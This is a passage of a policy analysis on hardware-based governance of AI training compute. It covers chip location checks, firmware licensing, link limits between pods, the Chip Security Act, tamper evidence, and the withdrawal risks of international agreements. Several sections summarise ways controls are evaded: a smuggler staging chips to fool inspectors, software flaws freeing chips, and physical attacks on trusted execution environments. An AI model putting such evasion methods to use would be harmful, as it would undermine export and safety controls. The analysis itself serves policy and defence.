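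Some other chip-level functions could also arrive quickly, such as checking where a chip is by measuring how long it takes to answer a message. Ansari cites work by Brass and Aarne on this method and rates the software version as near-term. A signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives ten milliseconds after the question, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Brass and Aarne expected a network of several dozen servers for these measurements to cost less than $1 million over several years. Location checks would not limit training, but they could help inspectors find the many chips that Epoch AI has been unable to match to a building.

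Confidential computing is another function that leading chips already have. The chip hides data and programs even from the machine's owner, and signs a statement of which software it is running. Harack and colleagues therefore think governments could quickly introduce checks based on it for an important part of the world's AI computing power, whereas new on-chip mechanisms would take several years. However, a large training run needs thousands of chips working together. According to Ansari, confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, and Nvidia had suggested adding this in a later generation.

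Governments could also retrofit existing servers, for example by enclosing each one in a sealed case with a supervisory processor on its network connection. This would bring some of the functions of a flexHEG to chips not designed for it, although the processor could not directly observe the work inside them. The case would also have to let in power and cooling, which makes it harder to seal than a case around a single chip.

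A retrofit avoids the years of waiting for new chips, but it still takes years to develop. Ansari quotes Petrie and colleagues' judgement that high standards of physical security "could take several years". CNAS suggested that university and commercial laboratories could develop tamper-proof enclosures, so some of the work could start without the chip makers. Work could also start before any treaty is signed. Harack and colleagues point out that engineers began developing inspection equipment for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty years before the United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987.

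Installing the enclosures would be a much larger job than limiting the links between pods. With eight chips per server, 20.2 million chips fill about 2.5 million servers. A thousand crews that each enclosed ten servers a day would need about 250 working days, while the pod example needed 200 crews for 200 days. The industry would also keep adding machines, and at current growth the new ones would have more computing power than all the old ones within a year. The crews would never catch up unless server manufacturers fitted the same enclosures in the factory.

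## Whose cooperation each measure needs

A government can order a data centre on its territory to slow its links, whether or not Nvidia approves. But it needs the cooperation of the company that designed the chips to change how they behave.

### Why chip makers are hard to bypass

If a government wrote its own firmware for offline licensing and ordered every data centre to install it, H100s would reject it. The chip checks for Nvidia's signature before it starts, and only Nvidia has the key that produces one. Nvidia added this check to protect customers from malicious firmware, but it also blocks firmware written by governments. A court could perhaps order Nvidia to hand over the key. Government engineers would still have to write firmware for a chip whose inner workings Nvidia mostly keeps secret, and a mistake could disable chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

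Controls in the silicon depend even more on the designer. TSMC manufactures chips from its customers' design files, so it couldn't easily add an off-switch that a customer had left out. A government also needs the designer's help for as long as the chips are in use, because the designer has to write and sign the repair if someone finds a flaw in a licence check.

For similar reasons, CNAS expects much of the development to take place inside the chip companies. More encouragingly, it says only a few governments would have to coordinate, because the supply chain for the most advanced chips lies in a small number of allied countries, including the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.

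There are also few chip companies, and some of them operate data centres themselves. Google and Amazon, for example, design chips mainly for their own data centres.

### Operators, suppliers and host governments

Limiting the links between pods first requires the operator's cooperation. The operator has to show inspectors every network in the building, stop work while crews fit the limiters, and let the inspectors return. The measure also needs a company to supply the limiters. Many companies make network equipment, so if one refuses, a government can go to another, whereas only Nvidia can supply Nvidia's firmware.

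A government can compel all of this cooperation by law at home, but its inspectors need the host state's permission to work abroad, and one visit may not be enough. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

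The United States does have some power over foreign operators, because they want to keep buying American chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, describes a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 16 November 2026 and brought into force three days later. Overseas data centres now need an American licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. If these are the units of the bureau's 2023 chip rule, an H100 counts for about 15,800 points:

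12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 400 trillion operations per second each, 760 H100s would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations. The rule therefore restricts training by Chinese companies quite tightly, without any change to the chips. But it depends on operators knowing who their customers are and reporting them honestly.

Chip makers can help here too. According to Faisal, Nvidia has begun to demand customer lists before it allocates chips to neoclouds, companies that buy AI chips and rent out their computing power. They can hardly refuse while chips are scarce.

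| Measure | Whose help it needs | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Link limits at home | Operators, any capable equipment supplier, inspectors | Operators who hide a network |
| Link limits in another country | The same, and the host government | The host government |
| Licensing through firmware | Every chip maker, and owners who install the update | A maker, or owners who refuse the update |
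| Controls in new chips | Every chip maker | A maker, or customers who buy from someone else |

### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia has already sold large numbers of chips with a cap on the speed of their links to other chips. On 26 August 2022 the American government told the company that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and the H100 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any future chip that matched the A100 in both processing performance and link speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security put a similar two-part test into its rule of 7 October 2022, with a link-speed threshold of 600 GB/s. A chip could therefore match the A100's processing performance and still fall outside the rule if its links were slower.

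Nvidia stood to lose up to $400 million of Chinese sales in that quarter. In early November it confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with 400 GB/s links, and that production had begun in the third quarter. In March 2023 it confirmed that it had made a similar version of the H100, called the H800.

| Chip | Speed of the fast links | Peak operations per second, 16-bit | Position under American rules for China |
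|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | 312 trillion | Needs a licence since 2022 |
| A800 | 400 GB/s | 312 trillion | Free of the 2022 test; needs a licence since October 2023 |
| H100 | 900 GB/s | 989 trillion | Needs a licence since 2022 |
| H800 | 400 GB/s | 989 trillion | Free of the 2022 test; needs a licence since October 2023 |
| H20 | 900 GB/s | 148 trillion | Designed to pass the October 2023 test |

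The A100 has twelve fast links and the H100 has eighteen, each running at 50 GB/s. Eight links give 400 GB/s, so Nvidia could probably reach that speed by switching off some links on an existing chip instead of designing a new one. This helps to explain why the A800 took weeks or months, while CNAS allows 18 months to four years for hardened chips. Nvidia also did not have to make the A800 resist a determined attacker or identify the other chips in its pod.

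The episode is still good evidence that a chip maker can act quickly when complying gives it access to a market. The government closed the Chinese market to fast chips but did not order Nvidia to slow its links. Nvidia did that itself so that it would have a version it could sell there.

The cap did little to prevent large training runs, however. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its model V3 in December 2024 and reported that it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s. The main run took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days, and covered 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use:

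6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

(3.3 × 10^24) / (2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip

This is about 85% of the 400 trillion that Meta got from each H100 with full-speed links. The comparison is rough because the models differ and DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic at 8-bit precision, which is faster. But a cap that leaves a developer near this speed is not much of an obstacle.

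DeepSeek's engineers had to work around the slower links. They reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for managing communication and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit. They also designed the model so that each layer sent a token to at most four servers. Some of this would have been useful on H100s too, so the cap probably reduced the chip's usable processing power by less than the 15% or so that was reserved.

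The threshold was far too high to stop training. In the Llama example, standard training needed only about 1 GB/s per chip between pods, and the H800 had 400 times that. Lowering the threshold would also have restricted the links inside a pod that inference needs, because the rule applied one number to all of a chip's connections. A fixed set avoids this problem.

On 17 October 2023 the bureau announced a new rule that dropped the test of link speed and judged chips by their processing performance, both in total and per unit of chip area. The A800 and the H800 now needed licences. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has the H100's full link speed of 900 GB/s but only about 15% of its speed at 16-bit arithmetic. Under both rules, Nvidia reduced what the rule measured and kept as much as it could of everything else. Governments should expect any chipmaker to do the same, so a threshold has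 to measure what they want to limit.

The looser rule also had effects after the bureau replaced it. V3 came out 14 months after the bureau announced the new rule, and its developers were still using the chips that the old rule had allowed.

### The Chip Security Act

American legislators have since turned to a different chip-level function, checking where a chip is. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the Senate in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a matching bill in the House. The bill is meant to catch smuggling to China and would not limit training. But it is the closest Congress has come to requiring a control on AI chips, and the arguments over it would probably return in any debate about stronger controls.

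The first version of the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every advanced chip before export. The department then had a year to study further mechanisms and up to two more years to require those it found appropriate. The study had to cover protection against tampering and ways to verify what a chip is working on or change how an illegally acquired chip functions. Verifying a chip's work could have been a first step towards controls on training.

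Later versions are much weaker. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July of that year, extends the 180 days to one year and requires chips to be "secured by" a mechanism rather than "outfitted with" one. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill, no longer requires the mechanism to be in the chip.

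| | As introduced, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | A check for illegal diversion within one year |
| Accepted methods | Software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms that verify location | Site audits, statements by trusted companies, location signals, or other reliable methods |
| Further mechanisms | The department must require those it finds appropriate, within about three years | The department may require them, within about four years |
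| Verifying a chip's work | Part of the study | No longer listed |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | The Act does not direct the department to require them |
| Chips inside the United States | Covered only if exported | Expressly excluded |

An exporter could satisfy the Chip Security Act by sending auditors to count the chips in a foreign data centre. Such an audit is a facility-level measure and, like any other inspection, depends on the operator and the host state. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) similarly lists audits, legal statements and location trackers as possible mechanisms under the House committee's version. It estimates that the government would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031. They would write regulations, process licences and prepare reports, which is a much smaller job than inspecting the links in every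 large data centre.

The bill has had broad support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga. In July, senators were preparing to add it and two other export bills to their version of the defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Congress passes a defence bill every year, so measures that might fail alone are often added to it.

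The bills gained momentum in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned over a personal scandal that raised security concerns. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes an expert who thought President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congressional negotiators released their agreed text on 8 December. A Swedish news report, Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), says the text includes the Chip Security Act, though both chambers still had to vote on the text.

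By then, nineteen months had passed since Cotton introduced the bill. If the final law keeps the one-year deadline, the first requirement will apply around the end of 2027. Nvidia took at most a few months to start producing the A800.

### How well location checks work

The strictest method in the June amendment measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Singapore, for example, is roughly 1,900 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest large part of China. Light takes almost 13 milliseconds to make the round trip, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 12 milliseconds cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

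*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports critics' view that smugglers could easily fool such location checks with proxies or artificial delays. This criticism is fair for checks that rely on an internet address, but weaker if the chip signs each answer with its own secret key and the server measures the response time, because a delay can only make the chip seem further away. A smuggler would have to extract the key and use it in Singapore, or tamper with the chip in some other way.

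Missing answers are a bigger problem. Some data centres have no internet connection, for security reasons, and CSIS points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. A missing answer is therefore poor evidence of smuggling, and someone would have to visit the site. The method is also imprecise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country, but inspectors would still have to find the building.

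Cost is a weak objection. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million and that 100 to 500 servers around the world would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Designing a leading AI chip, by comparison, costs more than $500 million. CSIS also argues that the original six-month deadline was unrealistic because major changes to a chip take two to three years, but a firmware update is not a major change, and supporters never asked for new silicon within six months.

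The more basic limitation is that knowing a chip's location reveals little about its use. The user of a chip in Singapore may be a local university or a Chinese military contractor connecting over the internet.

### Nvidia's objections and its own software

Nvidia's position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a control the owner cannot remove is a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states will try to exploit. He did not object to monitoring software that customers choose to use. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* extends this argument to location checks.

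The argument has some force against an off-switch but much less against a location check. Anyone who stole the keys to an off-switch could disable the chips or hold their owners to ransom, and the keys would be more attractive the more chips the switch controlled. A location check requires a chip to answer a signal, which gives an attacker more firmware to probe, but the answer doesn't give anyone the power to stop the chip.

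Supporters reply that the Act contains no kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* describes the bill as explicitly forbidding such mechanisms. That overstates the provision it quotes, which only prevents the Act from being read as requiring a feature that hinders a chip's functions. In the June amendment, this provision is in a list of exceptions that also leaves the government's other enforcement powers unchanged. Nvidia's worry also had more basis in the first version of the bill, which provided for a study of ways to change how smuggled chips function.

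Offline licensing, embedded off-switches and flexHEGs all limit training by stopping or slowing the chip. If the final Act includes this concession, a government that wanted to use any of them would need another law.

The industry has also disputed whether location checks are possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, who worked on the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, recalls them telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) credits the story to MIT Technology Review and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster sponsors the bill, so he is not a neutral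 witness, but Nvidia's later conduct supports his account.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). The tool could also indicate which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

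Huang's view of smuggling had also changed. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) contrasts his May 2025 statement that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" with his statement to senators on 3 December 2026 that smuggling did occur.

Nvidia has introduced part of what the bill would require, under political pressure but before any law. This supports Foster's claim that the technology is within reach. But the step is limited. Nvidia has given no start date, and according to Voltgrid News the tool covers 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted. The requirement applies to customers who buy openly from Nvidia, while smugglers often use shell companies and resellers.

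### China's fear of back doors

Foreign buyers have reasons to distrust controls in American chips. In July 2025, a few weeks after the Trump administration reversed a restriction on Nvidia selling its H20 chip to China, the Chinese internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in the chip. CSIS reports that the regulator cited claims by American experts that such chips could track their location or be disabled remotely. Nvidia strongly denied that the H20 had a back door.

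The concern is reasonable, though the complaint may have been partly tactical, because China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. A government that depended on chips with a foreign off-switch could lose much of its computing power in a crisis. China would also find it very hard to confirm that a complicated foreign chip has no hidden functions, and Nvidia would find it hard to prove this.

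CSIS compares the Chip Security Act with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency promoted in the 1990s. The Clipper chip let the government read users' messages, and foreign companies used the resulting outrage to sell alternatives. CSIS fears that European and Israeli chip makers could do the same now. The threat to Nvidia is smaller than this comparison suggests, because encryption was easy to replace and no European or Israeli company makes a chip that rivals Nvidia's best for large training runs. The threat would grow if one did.

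CNAS also discusses the Clipper chip, but as an example of bad design. It contrasts the chip with the security processor in Apple's iPhones, which blocks unauthorised software and protects the owner's data. CNAS thinks that AI chips could similarly let their users prove particular facts, such as how much computation they had done, without secret monitoring. That would address many worries about privacy but not the worry about being cut off, since an operating licence only works if somebody can refuse to renew it.

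### Giving makers a reason to comply

Judging by the A800, access to a market can motivate a chip maker more than an appeal to safety. CNAS proposes using this incentive deliberately, through "advance export market commitments". The government would publish a list of security features and promise better access to foreign markets to companies that build them in. For instance, it could promise not to extend export controls to more countries, or to stop refusing licences by default for low-risk customers in China. The idea comes from vaccines, where governments have guaranteed a market in advance to encourage development. For chips, the government would not need to spend public money, because it would be allowing sales that its own rules would otherwise block.

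The Chip Security Act offers a weak form of this incentive. Both versions of the bill let the Commerce Department recommend looser export rules for chips with approved mechanisms, but don't require it to adopt them. A company deciding whether to spend years on a hardened chip would want a firmer commitment than that. The Office of Sen. Tom Cotton's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* presents wider access to American technology as one of the bill's benefits.

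A chip maker would also have reason to doubt a government's promise. Nvidia could sell the A800 and the H800 freely for about a year or less before the US government changed its export rules. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for the H20 too, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments before the policy changed again that summer. A maker might therefore reasonably ask for a contract or a law.

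Market access is also a weaker incentive if makers can get it without adding a control. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, an improved H100 with full-speed links, to China. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills in the defence package, would ban sales of the more powerful Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. A ban that exempted chips with an approved control would recreate the incentive that produced the A800. This time the government would have to test that the control limits training, and China would have to be willing to buy the chips.

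### Makers outside American reach

American export rules and rewards have little influence over companies such as Huawei, which designs Ascend AI chips for the Chinese market. The United States can still make it harder for Huawei to get chips made. CSIS repeats an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, which suggests that it still needed foreign factories. But stopping that supply would only reduce the number of Huawei's chips, without adding controls to the rest, and would give China another reason to build its own factories.

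Even a small outside maker could matter. Suppose that every other company adds a control from 2027 and that one maker without it supplies 5% of the world's AI computing power. In the growth example used for replacing old chips, the world total reaches 649 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029:

649 million × 5% ≈ 32 million H100-equivalents

The 5% is only an illustration, but the result is four-fifths of the entire world total at the end of 2026.

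If customers prefer chips without controls, makers that refuse controls will also take sales from those that accept them, and the uncontrolled share of chips will grow. The June amendment has a waiver that the Commerce Department could use if the mechanisms put an undue burden on American competitiveness and enough foreign chips without them were on the market. The waiver protects American companies, but it also means that if Huawei succeeds, the requirement could end for everyone else.

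If China joined an agreement to limit training, it could order Huawei to add a control to its chips. The United States would then have to trust Huawei's designs and signing keys, just as China would have to trust Nvidia's. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two guarantee processors, made by opposing blocs, to address this problem, but that would require rival chip companies to cooperate on the most sensitive part of their products.

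A limiter on a cable works much the same with Huawei's Ascend chips as with Nvidia's H100, and neither company has to reveal its firmware. Inspectors would need to know how each maker's machines are wired, but they and the operators can check this on site. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, for example, spreads 384 tightly linked chips and their switches over 16 racks, so many of the cables between those racks are internal connections of a single system. For an agreement that includes China, the facility-level measure needs the Chinese government's consent to inspections. The chip-level control needs that government, Huawei and Nvidia to agree on what goes into the chips.

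## How well each measure resists tampering and withdrawal

Al Ramiah and colleagues expect a limit inside a chip to be more robust than a slow cable. Whether they are right depends on who wants to defeat the limit and whether that party minds getting caught.

### Three kinds of opponent

CNAS distinguishes three settings, which O'Gara and colleagues also use. In a "minimally adversarial" setting, attackers spend little and are very keen to avoid discovery. In a "covertly adversarial" one, they will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden. In an "openly adversarial" one, they spend very heavily and don't care who finds out. The attackers might be, respectively, a careless firm, a firm that cheats in secret and a state that openly breaks a treaty. The table gives a rough judgement of how each measure would fare in each setting.

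| Measure | Careless firm | Firm cheating in secret | State in open breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link limit with inspections | Holds | Holds if inspectors know every link and cameras cover the time between visits | Fails within days |
| Licence in firmware | Holds | Uncertain, because one software flaw could free every chip of that model | Probably fails |
| Tamper-evident chip | Holds | Holds if someone examines the chips | Reveals the breach but doesn't stop it |
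| Tamper-proof chip | Holds | Holds | Would hold, but nobody has built one for AI |

Any of these measures is enough for a firm that forgets to install an update or fit a limiter to a new rack. A government can therefore choose the quickest and cheapest measure for domestic rules that most companies intend to follow.

A firm that cheats in secret would first look for a flaw in the software. Ansari thinks that signed firmware and similar protections, which the H100 already has in some form, can in principle deal with such flaws. But Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining is a discouraging precedent. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally lifted it on one graphics card by releasing the wrong driver. By May 2022, the company NiceHash was offering software that restored full mining speed on most of the affected cards. A licence check is simpler than that limit, but the incentive to break it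 would be much greater.

A software flaw is especially dangerous because anyone can use the same method on a million chips. Ansari expects that states with specialised laboratories could physically alter individual chips, but that altering thousands one by one would cost too much even for them. A state would do better to tamper with the chips' design or manufacture, so that every chip has the same hidden flaw. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) found that no single technique protects sufficiently against such changes, and recommends several layers of defence.

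Rivals can check network equipment more easily than a chip with 80 billion transistors. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose sending all traffic in and out of an AI cluster through a gateway that contains no processor both sides have to trust. The gateway uses passive splitters like those in network taps, and the two sides generate any random numbers jointly so that neither can choose the result. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

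### Why tamper evidence needs visitors

O'Gara and colleagues call a chip tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly and cheaply notice an attack, even though the chip does nothing to prevent it. A tamper-resistant chip puts an attack beyond the budget of some attackers but not all. A tamper-proof chip is one that no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to tamper with. A chip that is tamper-proof against a company may therefore be only tamper-resistant if the attacker is a state.

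Tamper evidence, such as a broken seal, is useful only if someone checks for it. CNAS therefore considers it sufficient where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware, and sees tamper-proofing as a way to reduce the need for visits. Ansari also favours tamper evidence for treaties, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors use seals and cameras to detect the misuse of nuclear material.

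The inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose that a data centre has 100,000 H100s and its owner tampers with 10,000 of them, enough to perform 10^25 operations in about a month. If inspectors choose 30 chips at random, the chance that at least one shows signs of tampering is:

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

A cheater willing to take a year could do the same run with about 800 chips. Thirty checks would have only a 21% chance of finding an altered chip, and inspectors would need about 375 checks for a 95% chance. These figures assume that the owner cannot swap the altered chips for intact ones before the visit, so the inspectors also need a reliable register of chips.

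Tamper-evident chips have an advantage over slow cables because damage to a chip's seal is permanent, so an inspector who comes six months late can still find it. An operator who secretly reconnects a cable can disconnect it again before the next visit. A link limit therefore needs its own seals or cameras that run all the time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends cameras of the grade the IAEA uses, but notes that these are not commercially available. The best commercial model it identifies has a security chip and digital certificates, but the manufacturer's documents don't show whether it embeds the time and place in its recordings.

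Tamper-proof chips could in theory make visits unnecessary, but their enclosures must be able to detect and respond to an intrusion at any time. This requires either power, even during shipping, or a physical structure that itself supplies a key the chip needs. False alarms must also be extremely rare. If each chip gave one false alarm every 100 years, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 1,000 a year. If each alarm permanently disabled a $30,000 chip, this would cost about $30 million a year. False alarms would cost much less if the enclosure only recorded them, but someone would then have to visit the site to read the record.

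In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart suggested in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes that reasonable assurance would require some combination of inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and on-chip mechanisms. At sensitive sites, it would give foreign inspectors less access and rely more on automated methods. Governments would therefore most want tamper-proof chips in military data centres, where the owner also has the most resources to attack them.

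### What existing secure hardware protects against

Confidential computing relies on a secure part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, to hide data from a machine's owner and sign statements about the machine's software. Governments could use these statements to check a data centre's activity only if the owner cannot forge them.

In 2025 academic researchers published several practical attacks on these secure parts, all of which required physical access to the server. Intel (2025) acknowledged that two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, could expose the keys its processors use to sign statements. Those two worked only on servers with an older type of memory, but a later attack, TEE.fail, also worked on the latest protections from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail undermined the signed statements of Nvidia's AI chips too, because Nvidia's system relies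 on the secure part of an Intel or AMD processor. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

The makers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) calls physical attacks "out of scope" and announces no fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that its memory encryption gives limited secrecy against someone with physical access and no protection against altered data. Nvidia promises slightly more: *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says the company's design covers "basic physical attacks" but not "sophisticated physical attacks". That promise is hard to keep if the processor next to the AI chip comes from a company that excludes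 both kinds of attack.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that guarding against physical access is the very purpose of these secure parts. The makers' position is easier to defend for ordinary customers. A bank that rents computing power mainly fears hackers and dishonest staff, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that machines in a closely guarded data centre are harder to attack physically. But if a government wants to limit what the data centre's owner does, the guards work for the owner it is trying to limit.

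Chip makers have since improved some protections. In December 2025, AMD issued fixes for another flaw that required physical access, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says that this flaw, too, falls outside the protection AMD promises. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes a new memory check at start-up, whose result appears in the processor's signed statement. However, *TEE Anchor* traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way the processors encrypt memory, which only new hardware can fully correct, so servers already in data centres will keep the weakness.

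These findings weaken measures that rely on signed reports, including the quick checks through confidential computing that Harack and colleagues suggested. They bear less on a limit inside the AI chip itself, since the attacks did not make an H100 accept altered firmware or skip a licence check. But the attacks are still a bad sign for chip-level controls in general, because nobody designed the existing protections to keep a chip's owner out. Ansari quotes RAND's finding that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

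Outsiders also find it hard to judge how good the protections are. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's confidential computing, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. O'Gara and colleagues add that most research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other small devices, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and needs constant cooling.

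Better protection also takes up space on the chip. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each security block in Petrie's embedded off-switch once designers add defences against physical attacks. If each block needed ten times as many, 10,000 blocks would take up about 5% of an H100 instead of 0.5%, which would be noticeable but hardly prohibitive.

### Leaving the agreement

A state that no longer wants to comply can expel the inspectors. In December 2002 North Korea removed the IAEA's seals from its nuclear site at Yongbyon, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and restarted a reactor the next month. The seals and cameras alerted other governments to the breach at once, but they could not prevent the restart.

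Limits on links between pods would fail in the same way, and other governments might have very little time to react. Suppose that a state has the equivalent of a million H100s, each performing 400 trillion operations per second. Once it has restored the fast links, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes:

10^26 / (10^6 × 4 × 10^14) = 250,000 seconds ≈ 3 days

A state with 100,000 H100s would need about a month. Governments could gain time by removing the fast network equipment from the country instead of leaving it in place with a switch that turns it back on, but the state might have spares or make its own.

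Even a perfectly tamper-proof licence might not work fast enough. Petrie's example licence for the firmware scheme lasts just under a week. If a state left the agreement just after renewing all its licences, its million H100s could still perform:

10^6 × (4 × 10^14) × 588,000 seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP

That is more than twice the forbidden run. With half-day licences, the state could perform only about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP before its chips stopped. A flexHEG that enforces a ceiling on each run would avoid this problem, because the ceiling would still apply during the last licence period.

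Easy reversal has advantages too. A government that isn't sure an agreement is wise may sign more readily if it can restore its data centres afterwards. If the limit turns out to be badly chosen, inspectors can change the equipment in weeks. But rivals who know the limit could disappear within days may keep preparing for that, for example by planning large training runs.

Controls built into chips are harder to undo on a given chip, but they last only as long as the chip is worth using. A state that makes its own chips could leave the controls out of its next generation. If its computing power grew by 2.5 times a year, the old controlled chips would provide only 16% of it after two years. Chip-level controls are slow to introduce because older chips have to be replaced, and removing them this way would be just as slow.

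Hardened chips may take five and a half to eight years to arrive, and a state without good chips of its own could use that time to develop some. The analysts Ansari reviews disagree widely about China's progress. One considers China generations behind in important parts of chipmaking, while another describes Chinese chips that approach recent Western designs. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up the rival's own chip industry. A permanent foreign off-switch would give a state even more reason to build its own industry. Chip-level controls therefore last longest in countries that cannot make advanced chips, which are also the least likely to train the largest models.

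Aarne and Petrie see value in rules that are hard to leave. They argue that a militarily strong state falling behind in AI might otherwise feel pressure to use its military advantage before it is too late. If chips accepted new rules only with the signatures of all or most member states, that state would keep a say in how others use AI. Aarne and Petrie even think a mature scheme might let most AI computing power go largely untracked and uninspected. This would require enclosures that states cannot defeat, and Petrie and colleagues concede that early flexHEGs may have to compromise on security.

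### Who holds the off-switch

Whoever can refuse a licence can shut down another country's AI. At present that power would probably belong to the United States and its allies. Ansari regards this as a political obstacle that better engineering cannot remove, and points out that even the IAEA cannot disable a nuclear plant remotely. A government could also abuse this power at home, for example to protect large AI companies from competitors or to suppress academic research. A limiter on a cable gives inspectors much less power, since they can report a violation but cannot stop the data centre.

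One reply is that licences could require the approval of several governments. This prevents any one of them from permitting a forbidden run alone, but it doesn't necessarily prevent one from shutting chips down. A chip stops unless it gets a new licence, so each signature that a licence requires also makes it easier to block. With five governments, the numbers are:

| Signatures needed for a licence | Governments needed to permit a forbidden run | Refusals needed to stop the chips |
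|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

If licences required unanimous approval, any one government could shut off the chips by withholding its approval. Requiring approval from three of the five governments is the obvious compromise, but three allies could then refuse licences for the other two countries' chips.

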